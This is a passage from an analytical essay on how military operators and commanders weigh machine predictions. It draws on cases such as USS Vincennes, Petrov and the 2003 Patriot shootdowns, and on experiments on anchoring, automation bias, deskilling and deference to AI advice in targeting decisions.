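Soldiers can also become more ready to shoot when they see less clearly. *Emotional, physiological, biochemical, and behavioral responses to acute stress and uncertainty* describes an experiment on military personnel who had to tell enemies from friends in clearer and less clear images, sometimes under threat of an electric shock. With the less clear images, they were worse at telling the two apart and more inclined to shoot, so they hit more enemies but also more friends. In effect, they had lowered their threshold for shooting, much as an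 engineer might lower the threshold of a piece of software. The threat of a shock made them respond sooner and with less confidence, but had no detectable effect on how well they told friend from foe.

Psychologists often model decisions as a gradual build-up of evidence, and *Basic Processes in Dynamic Decision Making* applies this approach to shooting. The person takes in one glimpse after another until there is enough evidence for "shoot" or "don't shoot". An expectation can give one answer a head start, so that it needs fewer glimpses, or it can bias how the person interprets every glimpse. Extra time reduces the effect of a head start because later evidence outweighs it, but if the person's interpretation is biased, looking for longer can make them more certain of a mistake.

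A second experiment by Taylor suggests that a slight delay before firing can help officers avoid mistakes. He tested 313 officers in a similar scene, the radio station KUNM reported. Mistaken shootings fell from 64 per cent among officers who pointed the gun at the man to 30 per cent among those who held it at navel height. The lower position delayed a necessary shot by only about a tenth of a second. It also blocks less of the view, which may explain part of the drop. Where officers look seems to matter too. *Cognitive decision-making in police use of force*, a review of eye-tracking research, cites a study of elite officers who correctly shot armed suspects. The share of their gaze on the object in the suspect's hand rose from 18 to 71 per cent as the scene unfolded.

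A theory called predictive processing makes the stronger claim that the brain constantly predicts what the senses will deliver and uses the actual signals to correct the prediction. When the signals are poor, the prediction dominates, and a person may see what she expects. In 2019 the psychologists Joseph Fridman, Lisa Feldman Barrett and colleagues applied a theory of this kind to police decisions. On their account, an officer who shoots a man holding a phone may have had the experience of seeing a gun, and not merely have acted too soon on a blur, so telling her to trust her eyes would be bad advice.

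The theory that expectations change what people see is plausible, but the shooting experiments don't establish it. They mostly record who fired and how fast, and a bias toward shooting could produce the same percentages without changing what anyone saw. The theory also applies better to a glimpse of a dark object than to a number on a radar console, which is displayed clearly.

### When intuition deserves trust

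*Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) proposes two conditions under which an expert's fast predictions are reliable. The environment must be regular enough to offer valid cues, and the expert must have learned those cues through long practice with quick, clear feedback. Kahneman had spent much of his career documenting the errors of intuition, and Klein had spent his documenting its successes. They expected to disagree, but both accepted these conditions. Stock pickers and long-range political forecasters don't meet them, but nurses in neonatal units do, and some can detect a dangerous infection before a blood test shows it.

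Kahneman and Klein class warfare with poker, as an environment with valid cues but a lot of uncertainty, where good moves improve the odds without guaranteeing success. That seems fair for war in general, but targeting involves several kinds of prediction, and some meet the conditions for expertise better than others. An earlier review that Kahneman and Klein cite found real expertise among photo interpreters but poor performance among intelligence analysts, perhaps because a launcher looks much the same from month to month while an enemy's intentions change. An officer who is excellent at recognising launchers may feel just as sure when she predicts what the enemy intends, and her colleagues may believe her.

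Feedback is the harder condition to meet. When a warship warns an approaching aircraft and it turns away, the crew doesn't find out whether it was going to attack. The warning looks like a success either way. In some environments, people learn the wrong lesson from feedback. Kahneman and Klein describe an early twentieth-century doctor who predicted which patients would develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues without washing his hands between patients, and his predictions came true because he infected them. A patrol that treats a neutral village as hostile could similarly turn it hostile and seem to confirm its own prediction.

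Exercises can provide better feedback, because the organisers know what each target really was. But crews also learn the base rate in training, so if nearly every unidentified aircraft turns out to be an attacker, they will come to expect attackers.

Confidence does not make a judgement reliable when the conditions are not met. Kahneman and Klein note that confidence often depends on how well the information fits together rather than on how good it is. Ramos (2026), in *We Shot the Wrong People*, describes an example from when he led a Ranger platoon in Afghanistan in 2009. Twenty hours into a firefight, radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was closing in. His snipers reported movement, his machine-gun team confirmed it, and he authorised them to fire. They hit the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded. The three sources agreed, but if the intercepts had already led the snipers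 and machine-gun team to expect an approaching enemy, their reports added less evidence than they seemed to.

The philosophers Wood and Rebera (2026) trust intuition more. In *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, they argue that soldiers with good character and well-trained intuition can responsibly use systems whose workings they can't see. Their strongest point is that people notice things no designer thought to include. But Kahneman and Klein's conditions also apply to intuitions about software. Wood and Rebera note that engineers may retrain a system within weeks or months, so an operator's sense of when it goes wrong may be out of date soon after she acquires it.

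### USS Vincennes, 1988

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off for Dubai from Bandar Abbas, a joint civilian and military airfield. Seven minutes later the ship shot down the airliner, killing all 290 people on board.

The U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) shows why the crew of the USS Vincennes expected an attack. Intelligence had warned of one over the Fourth of July weekend, and Iran had recently moved F-14 fighters to Bandar Abbas. In the previous month, American ships in the area had issued 150 challenges, 125 of them to Iranian military aircraft and only two to airliners. But crews presumably challenge the aircraft that already worry them, and airliners were common in the region. More than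 1,000 commercial flights a week used the Gulf's airspace, and ten were due to leave Bandar Abbas on the day of the shootdown.

About three minutes into the flight, an operator saw a transponder code that the crew associated with Iranian F-14s. The code probably came from a military aircraft on the ground, because he had left his equipment pointing at the airfield for almost 90 seconds while the airliner flew on. He reported a possible F-14, and a colleague put that label on the large display. One officer jumped up and said "possible COMAIR", meaning a commercial aircraft. The captain raised a hand to acknowledge him.

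Shortly before the captain fired, the man relaying information about the aircraft reported that it was descending. The ship's tapes show it climbing until the first missile hit it at 13,500 feet. The captain's air-defence adviser could have read the true altitude on his console, but he passed on the report without checking because, he said, he "had no reason to doubt" his colleagues.

Navy medical specialists suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which a person unconsciously distorts data to fit a story he already believes. This has become the standard explanation, but the investigators also thought the man may have read out the falling range and others took it for altitude, or he may have confused the two numbers. One supervisor misremembered the plane's altitude as 7,800 feet, which matched the height of the falling wreckage 33 seconds after the missile struck. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial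 Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* reported that the first official account also mistakenly described the plane as diving.

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) uses the case as an example of the harm that algorithm aversion can do. It says that the Aegis system "correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner" and that the crew rejected this. The investigation contradicts that account. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote in it that Aegis was "never advertised as being capable of identifying the type of aircraft". The radar operators couldn't tell a large aircraft from a small one. An operator made the first identification, which was "unknown-assumed enemy".

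Aegis accurately recorded that the aircraft was climbing steadily and sending only the type of transponder code that airliners use, although military aircraft can send that type too. The crew misreported or overlooked these data. But Aegis had not identified the aircraft itself, so they had no machine identification to reject, and by then the display showed the crew's own F-14 label. The investigating officer, Rear Admiral William Fogarty, thought that if the captain had relied on the system's data alone, he might not have fired.

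The senior officers who reviewed the case disagreed about how much the altitude error mattered. General George Crist thought the report of a rapid descent might have been pivotal. Crowe thought this one report was unlikely to have been decisive, because so much else was uncertain and so little time was left. On USS Sides, about 18 miles away, two sailors thought the same track was a flight carrying pilgrims, and the captain concluded that it was no threat. His task was easier because his ship was neither in the gunfight nor in the plane's path.

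### Stanislav Petrov, 1983

Five years earlier, an expectation had prevented a mistake. On 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty at a Soviet early-warning centre near Moscow when the satellite system reported an American missile launch, and then four more. He correctly told his superiors that it was a false alarm. The satellites had apparently mistaken sunlight reflected from high clouds for missile launches.

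No official inquiry seems to be public, so the story rests largely on interviews Petrov gave years later. He said he had learned to expect a real first strike to involve a huge number of missiles, so five made no sense. He also didn't fully trust the system, which he knew was new, and no other source had confirmed the launches. By his own account, he was far from certain. His job was to report warnings, not launch missiles, so nobody can say what would have happened if he had reported this one as genuine.

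Petrov's probabilistic reasoning holds up well. An alarm is strong evidence of an attack only if a real attack would be likely to produce that alarm, and he thought a real one would look very different. But the same reasoning could have misled him. He would have had a reason to believe the alarm if the fault had produced hundreds of false launches, and he would have dismissed a real attack if the United States had begun with a small strike.

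### The Patriot batteries, 2003

During the invasion of Iraq, American Patriot air-defence batteries destroyed two friendly jets. On 23 March 2003, one battery hit a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait and killed both crew members. The British Ministry of Defence's board of inquiry found that the Patriot system had classified the plane as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. The criteria were very broad because they had to cover the many such missiles in use worldwide.

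The Patriot crew had been watching for Iraqi missiles, and their screen showed the approaching Tornado as one. They checked for an identification signal but got no reply. They had about a minute to decide whether to fire. The board noted that crews learned in training to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. If this crew had held fire, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. On 2 April a Patriot shot down an American F/A-18 and killed its pilot, after the system misclassified the jet as a ballistic missile.

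In 2005, a task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance and found that the system was largely automatic and that operators had learned to trust its software. The crews had prepared for missile attacks, but coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties while Patriots engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles. That is more than 4,000 friendly flights for each missile they engaged.

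### What the three cases have in common

| | What the equipment showed | What the operators expected | What they did |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Vincennes, 1988** | A climbing aircraft of unknown type | An Iranian attack | Shot down an airliner |
| **Petrov, 1983** | Five missile launches, all false | Far more missiles in a real attack | Reported a false alarm |
| **Patriot and Tornado, 2003** | An incoming missile, wrongly classified | Iraqi missiles | Shot down a friendly jet |

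Always trusting the machine would have led Petrov to the wrong decision, as it did the Patriot crew. It might have saved Flight 655, but only if the captain had trusted the altitude data over the stray transponder code, which also came from the ship's equipment. Trusting human judgement would have worked for Petrov, whose prior expectation led him to the right decision, but not on the Vincennes, where expectation led to the wrong one. The cases therefore support neither rule. Three famous cases also cannot show which rule would work more often, because crews who expected an attack and rightly held their fire are seldom investigated.

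Petrov had a specific idea of what a real attack would look like, so the alarm could fail to match it, whereas almost any evidence would have fitted the Vincennes crew's expectation of an attack. The reviewing officers pointed out that an attacker might use an airliner's route, send an airliner's code and keep its radar off, so none of these signs could rule out an attack. A steady climb would have been evidence against an attack, but the crew misread whether the plane was climbing.

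## How does a machine's prediction change the operator's own?

In Taylor's experiments, police officers heard one sentence from a dispatcher before they saw the man with the phone. Similarly, an operator with a decision-support system often receives the machine's prediction before she has studied the evidence. A prediction that is usually right should change her mind to some extent. But it can also change where she looks, how long she looks and how she interprets what she sees, and then her judgement is no longer an independent check on the prediction.

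Most of the evidence comes from medicine, where researchers can usually find out the right answer. Machine advice often helps there. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) describes a Swedish breast-screening trial of nearly 106,000 women, in which AI support raised the number of cancers found from 5.0 to 6.4 per 1,000 women. Problems arise when the machine is wrong. *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025) reviews 35 studies, including one in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with an AI's score beside each. The most experienced radiologists were right 82 per cent of the time when the score was correct and 46 per cent when it was wrong. For the least experienced, the figures were 80 and 20 per cent. If the images were equally difficult, a radiologist who ignored the scores would have done about equally well on both sets.

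### A number seen first

People who see a number before making an estimate tend to guess too close to it, which psychologists call anchoring. In 1974 Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described an experiment in which a rigged wheel of fortune stopped at 10 or 65, and people then estimated what percentage of the United Nations' members were African. The median guess was 25 among people who saw 10 and 45 among those who saw 65, although the wheel had nothing to do with the question.

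A score on a targeting screen is usually relevant, so an operator should take it into account. But when she has reason to doubt the score, anchoring makes her adjust too little. Suppose the software displays 85 per cent beside the truck at the grain store, and the analyst knows that such scores are right only about half the time in this region. She starts from 85, lowers her estimate to account for the region, and stops at 75 because that no longer seems too high.

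A machine's prediction can affect operators differently depending on whether they see it before or after making their own. Romeo and Conti report that people who saw a wrong AI suggestion before forming a view were more likely to agree with it. The effect was stronger when they had less time to decide and weaker when they had looked at the case for longer beforehand. But operators who answer first can also become anchored to their own answer. In an experiment on medical diagnosis, some doctors who had answered first kept their answer when the machine disagreed.

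### Looking for what fits the flag

After a machine flags a man as a possible fighter, an analyst may look mainly for signs that he is one. She finds calls to two known fighters in his phone records, and these seem conclusive, but she also needs to know how many other men in the town have made such calls. If 80 per cent of fighters have made them, and 60 per cent of other men have too because they are fighters' relatives or customers, the calls are only about 1.3 times as likely if he is a fighter as if he is not, so they are very weak evidence. His attendance record at a factory might have been more informative, but the flag gave her no reason to look for it.

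Highlighting part of an image can have the same effect. In another experiment in the review, radiologists saw heatmaps of the areas that had influenced an AI's suggestion. The maps improved their accuracy when the AI was right, but when it was wrong, the radiologists tended to find disease that wasn't there, probably because they concentrated on the highlighted areas and neglected the rest. Being sceptical of machines may not help much either. Radiologists in a different study rated advice lower when they thought it came from an AI, but relied on it anyway.

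Sometimes the operator already holds a belief and the machine's output only supports it. Romeo and Conti describe an experiment on employment decisions in which participants were more willing to act on a teacher's low score if the teacher's name sounded Moroccan than if it sounded Dutch. They followed the software selectively rather than deferring to it in general. A unit that distrusts one village might likewise accept the machine's flags there and question them elsewhere, so its mistakes would fall mostly on people it already suspected.

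### Counting the same evidence twice

An operator can also be too confident because she counts the same evidence twice. Suppose she thinks a building is equally likely to be a weapons store or a warehouse. She then receives a report that is nine times as likely if the building is a weapons store than if it is a warehouse. Her odds rise from even to 9 to 1, so she should be 90 per cent sure it is a weapons store.

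A second report arrives from another office and agrees with the first. If it rests on separate evidence of the same strength, the odds multiply by nine again, to 81 to 1, or almost 99 per cent. But if the second office only read the same file, its report adds nothing and she should stay at 90 per cent. The general rule is:

final odds = starting odds × strength of the first report × strength of the second, given the first

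A report's strength is how many times more likely the report is if the building holds weapons than if it doesn't. A separate report has a strength of 9, but a copy has a strength of 1 because it would agree with the original whether or not the building held weapons.

If she must be 95 per cent sure before attacking, she would hold back at the correct figure of 90 per cent but fire at the inflated 99 per cent. Of 100 such buildings, about ten would be ordinary warehouses, but she would expect only one. A third copy of the file would raise her estimate to 99.9 per cent.

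A human check can also be partly a copy of the machine's output. Suppose an analyst who has not seen the software's flag says "weapons store" for 90 per cent of real stores and 10 per cent of warehouses. Her agreement would be as strong evidence as the first report. If she sees the flag first, she says it for 95 per cent of stores and 60 per cent of warehouses, because she looks for details that fit the flag. Her agreement is now only about 1.6 times as likely if the building is a store as if it is a warehouse, and the probability that it is a store is about 93 per cent. A commander who hears that the software flagged the building and an analyst confirmed it may still put the probability at 99 per cent.

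Operators often can't tell that two reports come from the same source. An outdated map entry, like the one for the school in Minab, could feed a target list, a model's output and an analyst's briefing, and a commander might mistake the three for independent evidence. A shared-source error occurs when the machine and the person checking it are both wrong because they rely on the same faulty data.

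### When the system is usually right

An operator who checks a reliable system mostly finds that it was right. If one flag in 200 is wrong and each check takes three minutes, she has to check for ten hours, on average, to find one error. After a few weeks she checks each flag more briefly, and later she checks only the flags that seem odd. Each step is understandable, but eventually she approves a wrong flag that she would have caught with a full check.

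Psychologists call this automation complacency, though they disagree on whether it differs from automation bias. In 1993 Raja Parasuraman and colleagues had people monitor an automated system while doing other tasks. Participants noticed its failures much less often when its reliability stayed constant than when it varied. Romeo and Conti report that earlier reviews found undue trust can increase when a system is more accurate or its output is hard to verify.

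Checking less isn't always a mistake, because a more accurate system can let fewer errors through even if the operator catches a smaller share of them. If 10 per cent of flags are wrong and she catches four errors in five, 2 per cent of all flags are errors she misses. If a better system is wrong 1 per cent of the time and she catches only one error in five, the figure is 0.8 per cent. Sometimes people should not intervene at all. According to *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* (Kahn, 2025), the US Navy tells F/A-18 pilots to keep their hands off the control stick during a catapult launch, because the flight computer sets the angle better than they can and correcting it by hand makes a crash more likely. Targeting is different because an army may never learn whether it hit the right man, whereas the Navy can see at once whether a launch has worked.

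Operators who trust the system can also overlook whatever it hasn't marked. An analyst who sees a yellow box around the truck at the grain store may study the truck and not notice the children behind it. In 1999 Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested this with a simulated flight task. Participants with a reliable but imperfect automated aid missed events that the aid didn't flag, and did worse at monitoring than participants without one.

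Romeo and Conti cite a study in which people found it harder to notice that an AI had missed a target than that it had flagged something wrongly. Experience may not help much in catching these misses. In the mammogram experiment, the less experienced radiologists were more likely to accept a score that was too high, but all groups made similar numbers of omission errors.

The lower the detection rate, the less the absence of a flag should reassure an operator. In the province of 100,000 people, about one unflagged person in 930 was a fighter. The figure rose to one in 94 after the fighters began leaving their phones at home and the detection rate fell to 50 per cent, but the screen would look much the same.

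### After one visible mistake

Operators may also rely too little on a machine, often after they see it make an error. In 2015 Berkeley Dietvorst and colleagues found that people who had watched an algorithm make forecasts became less willing to rely on it, even when they had seen it do better than a person. People seem to expect a machine to be nearly perfect, so they take a single error as a sign that it doesn't work, while they forgive a colleague for a worse one. In *Artificial Intelligence as a Partner in Meta-Analysis*, Macnamara (2026) writes that people also prefer human judgement because humans can explain their decisions, have a reputation to protect and can take responsibility.

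An error should reduce an operator's trust in a machine less when it follows many correct answers. Suppose a crew thinks its new drone detector is equally likely to be good, with an error rate of 10 per cent, or poor, with an error rate of 30 per cent. If it errs on its first contact, the chance that it is poor rises to 75 per cent, so the crew has reason to worry. If the error comes after 20 correct answers, the chance that it is good is still 98 per cent. A crew that switches it off at that point loses a useful detector because they remember the latest error better than the earlier correct answers.

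First impressions of a system can also last too long. Romeo and Conti report that people who saw a system's strengths first relied on it more and made more errors, while those who saw its weaknesses first made fewer errors but underestimated it. They also cite research suggesting that people transfer their trust from one AI system to another, which they seldom do with human colleagues. A soldier who has seen one company's software fail may therefore distrust another company's without having tried it.

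Researchers disagree about how danger affects trust in machines. Shereshevsky (2026), in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, argues that people are often reluctant to rely on machines when the stakes are high, and that legal scholars who worry about automation bias have largely overlooked this. However, in one study that Romeo and Conti reviewed, participants trusted a warning system more when the risk was high, although it was only 70 per cent reliable. Experiments on military decisions have also found both reluctance and greater trust.

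### Options that never reach the screen

In *The Triage Trap*, an essay in War on the Rocks, US Army Reserve officer and data scientist Talbert (2026) defines the triage trap as a pattern in which AI determines which options reach a commander before the commander weighs any of them. This problem differs from the earlier ones, in which the operator saw a prediction and gave it too much or too little weight.

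Suppose software finds 400 possible targets and displays the ten that aircraft could hit soonest. The commander compares the ten carefully, rejects three that are too close to houses and picks the best of the rest. She may have shown no automation bias, but the display still limited her choice. The most important target might have been ranked 30th and so not shown, and the list didn't include watching the road for another day or not attacking. She decided which target to strike when she might have considered whether to strike at all.

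Talbert separates this from the Patriot shootdowns of 2003, where the crews could see the conflicting evidence but gave it too little weight. The two problems need different remedies. Training an operator to be sceptical may help her judge the ten targets, but she still won't see the other 390. Talbert wants military doctrine to specify when a system must display competing explanations, other targets or its own uncertainty, even if this takes longer.

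The boundary is less clear for things that the machine fails to flag. An operator who has the full video feed but doesn't look beyond the boxes the software draws is showing automation bias, but if the software has removed the feed, she can't see what it missed. An example from Talbert falls between the two. In a training exercise, software monitoring hotel cameras lost track of a man who left by a side door with his head down, wearing a simple disguise, and it gave that camera's feed a lower priority. An analyst later rewound the footage and recognised his uneven walk. Talbert offers this as an illustration, and the essay doesn't measure how often the trap occurs.

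A commander may feel that she has been thorough when she has considered only the part of a problem that an AI presented. Macnamara discusses a similar mistake among scientists, the "illusion of exploratory breadth". The ICRC's *Deciding under algorithms* (2026) argues that decision-support systems structure what commanders can "foresee, compare and justify" when they attack civilian infrastructure. If a model estimates the blast around an electricity substation but leaves out the hospital that depends on it, the commander may compare several weapons carefully without considering the hospital's patients.

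Human staffs also filter options, and a commander couldn't read 400 files. But she can ask a staff officer what he left out and why. Software may leave options out because of a ranking rule that nobody in the headquarters chose.

### More targets than anyone can weigh

Software that finds targets quickly leaves operators less time to assess each one, which strengthens their anchoring on its predictions. Hiring more analysts or building more accurate software could address this. Shereshevsky and Yuval Shany of the Hebrew University argue that an abundance of targets would still cause harm, even if every prediction were correct and every strike lawful.

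Their argument starts from international humanitarian law, which forbids some attacks, such as deliberate attacks on civilians, and permits others, but doesn't oblige an army to attack every lawful target. Armies have left many lawful targets alone, for moral or practical reasons or because they couldn't find them. To illustrate, Shereshevsky compares a human process that identifies 100 lawful targets in a year with an AI system that produces 50 a day, or 18,250 a year. The army is then no longer limited by a lack of targets, so the amount of destruction moves closer to the most that the law allows.

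Existing law doesn't prevent this, because its rule of proportionality compares the civilian harm expected from an attack with the military advantage, and doesn't cap the number of attacks. If each strike were lawful and expected to kill one bystander, going from 100 strikes to 18,250 would raise the number of bystanders killed from about 100 to about 18,250. The rule permits less civilian harm as an army moves down its list to less important targets, but it still leaves commanders a lot of discretion. Shereshevsky is most worried about wars in which hatred of the other side has already weakened moral restraint.

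Having many AI-generated targets may also change what a commander feels she has to justify. She doesn't have to explain why the army didn't attack a fighter it never found, but once his name is on a list, leaving him alone is a decision she may have to explain if he later kills a soldier. Talbert similarly warns that AI recommendations can lead to strikes a commander might otherwise have skipped.

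Shany and Shereshevsky consider, among other remedies, a stricter rule of proportionality for strikes that use these systems. The law could presume such a strike illegal if the expected civilian harm exceeded a fixed number, or it could allow such strikes only against high-value targets. Shereshevsky acknowledges that "high-value target" would be hard to define, and that the defenders might respond by placing more of their fighters among civilians. An attacker might also be tempted to switch the software off for a strike that exceeded the limit, even where the software would have made the prediction more accurate.

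The argument is theoretical, as Shereshevsky says, and nobody has made the comparison it depends on, between how widely an army attacks with targeting software and without it. Armies destroyed whole cities long before they had such software. In a bitter urban war, an army without it might attack just as widely while knowing less about what it was hitting. An army might also run out of bombs or aircraft before it ran out of targets, in which case a longer target list would change which targets it struck more than how many.

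### Skills that go unused

An analyst who once searched satellite images herself may spend two years accepting or rejecting boxes that software draws on them. If jamming then cuts off the software, she has to search the images herself with little recent practice. She may already have become worse at spotting the software's mistakes, since that takes some of the same skill.

Such a loss of skill is hard to measure. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) defines the effect as the difference between how well people decide without help after a period of using an algorithm and how well they would have decided if they had never used it. A negative difference means that they have lost skill. Comparing their unaided decisions before and after that period doesn't isolate the effect, because other things may have changed in the meantime.

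The best-known field evidence comes from Polish clinics that introduced AI for colonoscopies. Afterwards, experienced doctors working without it found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 22.4 per cent of procedures, down from 28.4 per cent before. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) sets out three objections to this evidence: there were only 19 doctors, the patients in the two periods differed in ways that affect detection, and the number of adenomas found per procedure didn't fall significantly.

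A Norwegian trial found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after they used AI. They counted the procedures in which a doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres:

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
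| **Inexperienced doctors** | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| **Experienced doctors** | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group changed significantly from the first period to the last, after adjustment for differences between patients. This is reassuring but not conclusive. The AI hadn't helped the experienced doctors, so they had little reason to depend on it, and the inexperienced doctors were still learning, which could have hidden a decline.

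Random assignment avoids some of these problems. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, gave some participants an AI assistant for a set of fraction problems and then removed it without warning. In their second experiment, with 585 people, participants who had been given the assistant solved 71 per cent of the last three problems, compared with 77 per cent for those who hadn't. People who said they had mostly asked it for answers solved 65 per cent, while those who had asked for hints solved 76 per cent, but this comparison was not randomised because participants chose how to use the assistant. The session took about 15 minutes, so the participants who had used it are very unlikely to have forgotten how to do fractions. More likely they had practised less or were making less effort.

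### Practical judgement

Ringquist and Thompson (2026), two instructors at the US Army's Command and General Staff School, think that commanders could lose practical wisdom, which is harder to measure than skill at detecting polyps or solving fractions. Their paper, *Artificial Intelligence and Data Biases*, takes the idea from Aristotle, who meant the ability to see what matters in a particular situation and decide well what to do. Aristotle thought that people acquire such qualities through practice, and become brave by doing brave things. Ringquist and Thompson add that deferring is also a kind of practice. A commander who keeps accepting recommendations gets into the habit of accepting them, and her judgement may weaken even if every recommendation was correct.

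Suppose an operator has approved 2,000 flagged targets in a year. The software then correctly identifies a launcher, but its crew seem to be walking away with their hands up. Nothing on the screen marks this as important. She needs to notice it, consider that they may be surrendering, and stop the strike. But she has had little recent practice in looking for reasons not to fire.

The argument doesn't imply that commanders should avoid the software. Ringquist and Thompson say that an officer who routinely ignores tools that could improve decisions also lacks prudence. Commanders have always relied on staff officers' advice, so the argument needs a reason why deferring to software is worse. One possible reason is that a commander can argue with a staff officer, and so exercises her judgement even when she ends up agreeing. Wood and Rebera, more hopefully, suggest that judgement is partly a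 finite resource. If they are right, a commander who leaves routine matters to a machine may have more judgement left for cases like the man with his hands up.

Nobody seems to have tested the claim about practical judgement directly. Ringquist and Thompson use Israel's targeting systems in Gaza as their case but do not address whether officers there lost any practical judgement. The nearest evidence is from Liu and colleagues. In their first experiment, people gave up on more problems after losing the assistant, but the difference was smaller and not statistically significant in their second experiment. An army could run a better test by training one group of officers with recommendations for a year and another without, then giving both groups the same exercises unaided. The examiners would first have to agree on what counts as good judgement.

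## In experiments, do people follow the machine too much or too little?

Much of the evidence on machine advice comes from clinics and classrooms, but a few research groups have tested military decisions. They gave people a machine's answer and asked them to identify an aircraft, or to decide whether to fire on a man or approve a strike. The results look contradictory. In some experiments, people gave up correct answers because a machine disagreed. In another, they trusted the machine less than a human analyst, and in another it had no detectable effect on what they did.

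How much reliance is too much depends on how accurate the machine and the person are. Suppose an analyst who sorts vehicles into launchers and trucks is right 80 per cent of the time, her software is right 90 per cent of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated. In 100 cases they will disagree about 26 times, and the software will be right in 18 of those. Unless she has a particular reason to doubt it in a given case, she should accept the software's answer whenever they disagree. If the software were right only 70 per cent of the time, they would disagree 38 times and she would be right in 24 of those, so she should keep her own answer. Knowing only how often people changed their minds in an experiment is therefore not enough to tell whether they did so too often.

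### When the machine disagrees

In the largest experiment, Horowitz and Kahn (2023, *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*) asked 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China, Russia and Japan, to decide whether aircraft in pictures belonged to their own country or to an enemy. Participants practised on five pictures, with feedback after each. They then had 7 or 10 seconds to judge each of ten more, in which some of the aircraft's features were partly or completely hidden. After most answers, they received advice, supposedly from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer.

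Participants changed their first answer in 23 per cent of the rounds with advice. This understates the influence of the advice, which contradicted them only about half the time. There were two possible answers, and the researchers gave correct and incorrect advice at random and about equally often, so the advice would oppose anyone's first answer in about half of all rounds. If nobody changed an answer that the adviser had confirmed, participants gave way in about 46 per cent of disagreements.

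It is hard to say whether that was too often, because the average participant got only 53 per cent of the practice pictures right, and someone who is little better than guessing loses almost nothing by taking advice. The advice was no better than chance, but participants couldn't know this. The researchers told some of them that the adviser had "undergone extensive testing and training" for the task, and others that it was still in training.

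Participants changed their answers most often when the adviser was described as a fully trained human analyst. When it was described as still in training, they followed the AI more often than the human. Apparently they trusted a human expert most, but expected a half-trained machine to do better than a person at the same stage.

Horowitz and Kahn were mainly interested in how reliance on AI varies with what people know about it. They built an index from participants' knowledge of AI, familiarity with it and experience using it. People at the bottom of the index changed their answers on an AI's advice in an estimated 20 per cent of rounds. The figure rose to 25 per cent for people who knew a little more and fell to 16 per cent at the top. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people with slight knowledge of a subject overestimate how well they understand it.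 On their reading, beginners are wary of AI, people with a little knowledge trust it too much, and experts trust it about the right amount.

The curve only partly supports this reading. It counts every changed answer, including those that corrected a mistake, so a lower figure isn't necessarily better. The upper end of the curve is also based on few people, since three-quarters of participants scored below about 0.31 on an index that ran up to 0.86. The results for participants who had done badly in practice are better evidence. Among them, the share of changes that corrected a mistake rose from about 50 per cent to nearly 70 per cent as their background in AI increased.

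People deferred to the machine more often in a simulation of drone strikes. Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, tested 135 students in a laboratory and then 423 American adults online. Participants saw eight aerial photographs in about five seconds, each with a symbol that marked the people there as enemies or civilians. One photograph then reappeared without its symbol. Participants said which symbol it had carried, heard a robot's opinion, answered again, and decided whether to fire a missile. Beforehand, the researchers had shown them pictures of children and of the damage from a drone strike to make them take the task seriously.

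The robot's opinion was random. When it contradicted them, students in the laboratory reversed their answer 58 per cent of the time, and online participants did so 67 per cent of the time. The students' first answers were right in 72 per cent of trials, but when the robot disagreed, only 54 per cent of their final answers were right. Online, accuracy fell from 65 to 41 per cent, which is worse than guessing. Participants also reversed their choice to fire or hold back in 62 per cent of disagreements in the laboratory and 67 per cent online.

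The robot's agreement also made participants who kept their answer about 16 points more confident on a scale of 0 to 100, although it was no evidence that they were right. An operator may likewise feel surer of a hunch when her software agrees with it.

In the online experiment by Holbrook and colleagues, participants deferred to a humanoid with a face in 68 per cent of disagreements, to a talking machine with cameras in 69 per cent and to a machine that only displayed text in 65 per cent. The team had expected a humanlike robot to be more persuasive. The small difference suggests that targeting software can sway the person reading its output without a voice or a face.

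Holbrook and colleagues call this overtrust, which is correct given the robot's actual accuracy. But participants had little means of discovering that accuracy. They never learned whether an answer had been right, and the robot had told them that it could process such images, though it might make mistakes. It would also have been difficult to tell that something was wrong from how often the robot disagreed with them, although the researchers suggest that people might have noticed. It disagreed in six of the 12 trials, and a robot that was right 90 per cent of the time would have disagreed with the average student in about four. Online participants also rated the robot as more capable than themselves, and someone who believes that should usually defer to it. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that people readily assume a machine is competent than that they ignore signs that it isn't.

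It was also a memory test about symbols, and Holbrook and colleagues say that it doesn't resemble how armed forces identify targets. In one mildly encouraging result, participants who had first seen civilians were less likely to reverse their answer than those who had first seen enemies, so the robot's disagreement was less likely to change a decision to spare into a decision to kill than the reverse.

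### Are future officers harder to mislead?

Students and online volunteers may not behave like soldiers. Kahn and colleagues repeated the aircraft experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the nine-country survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

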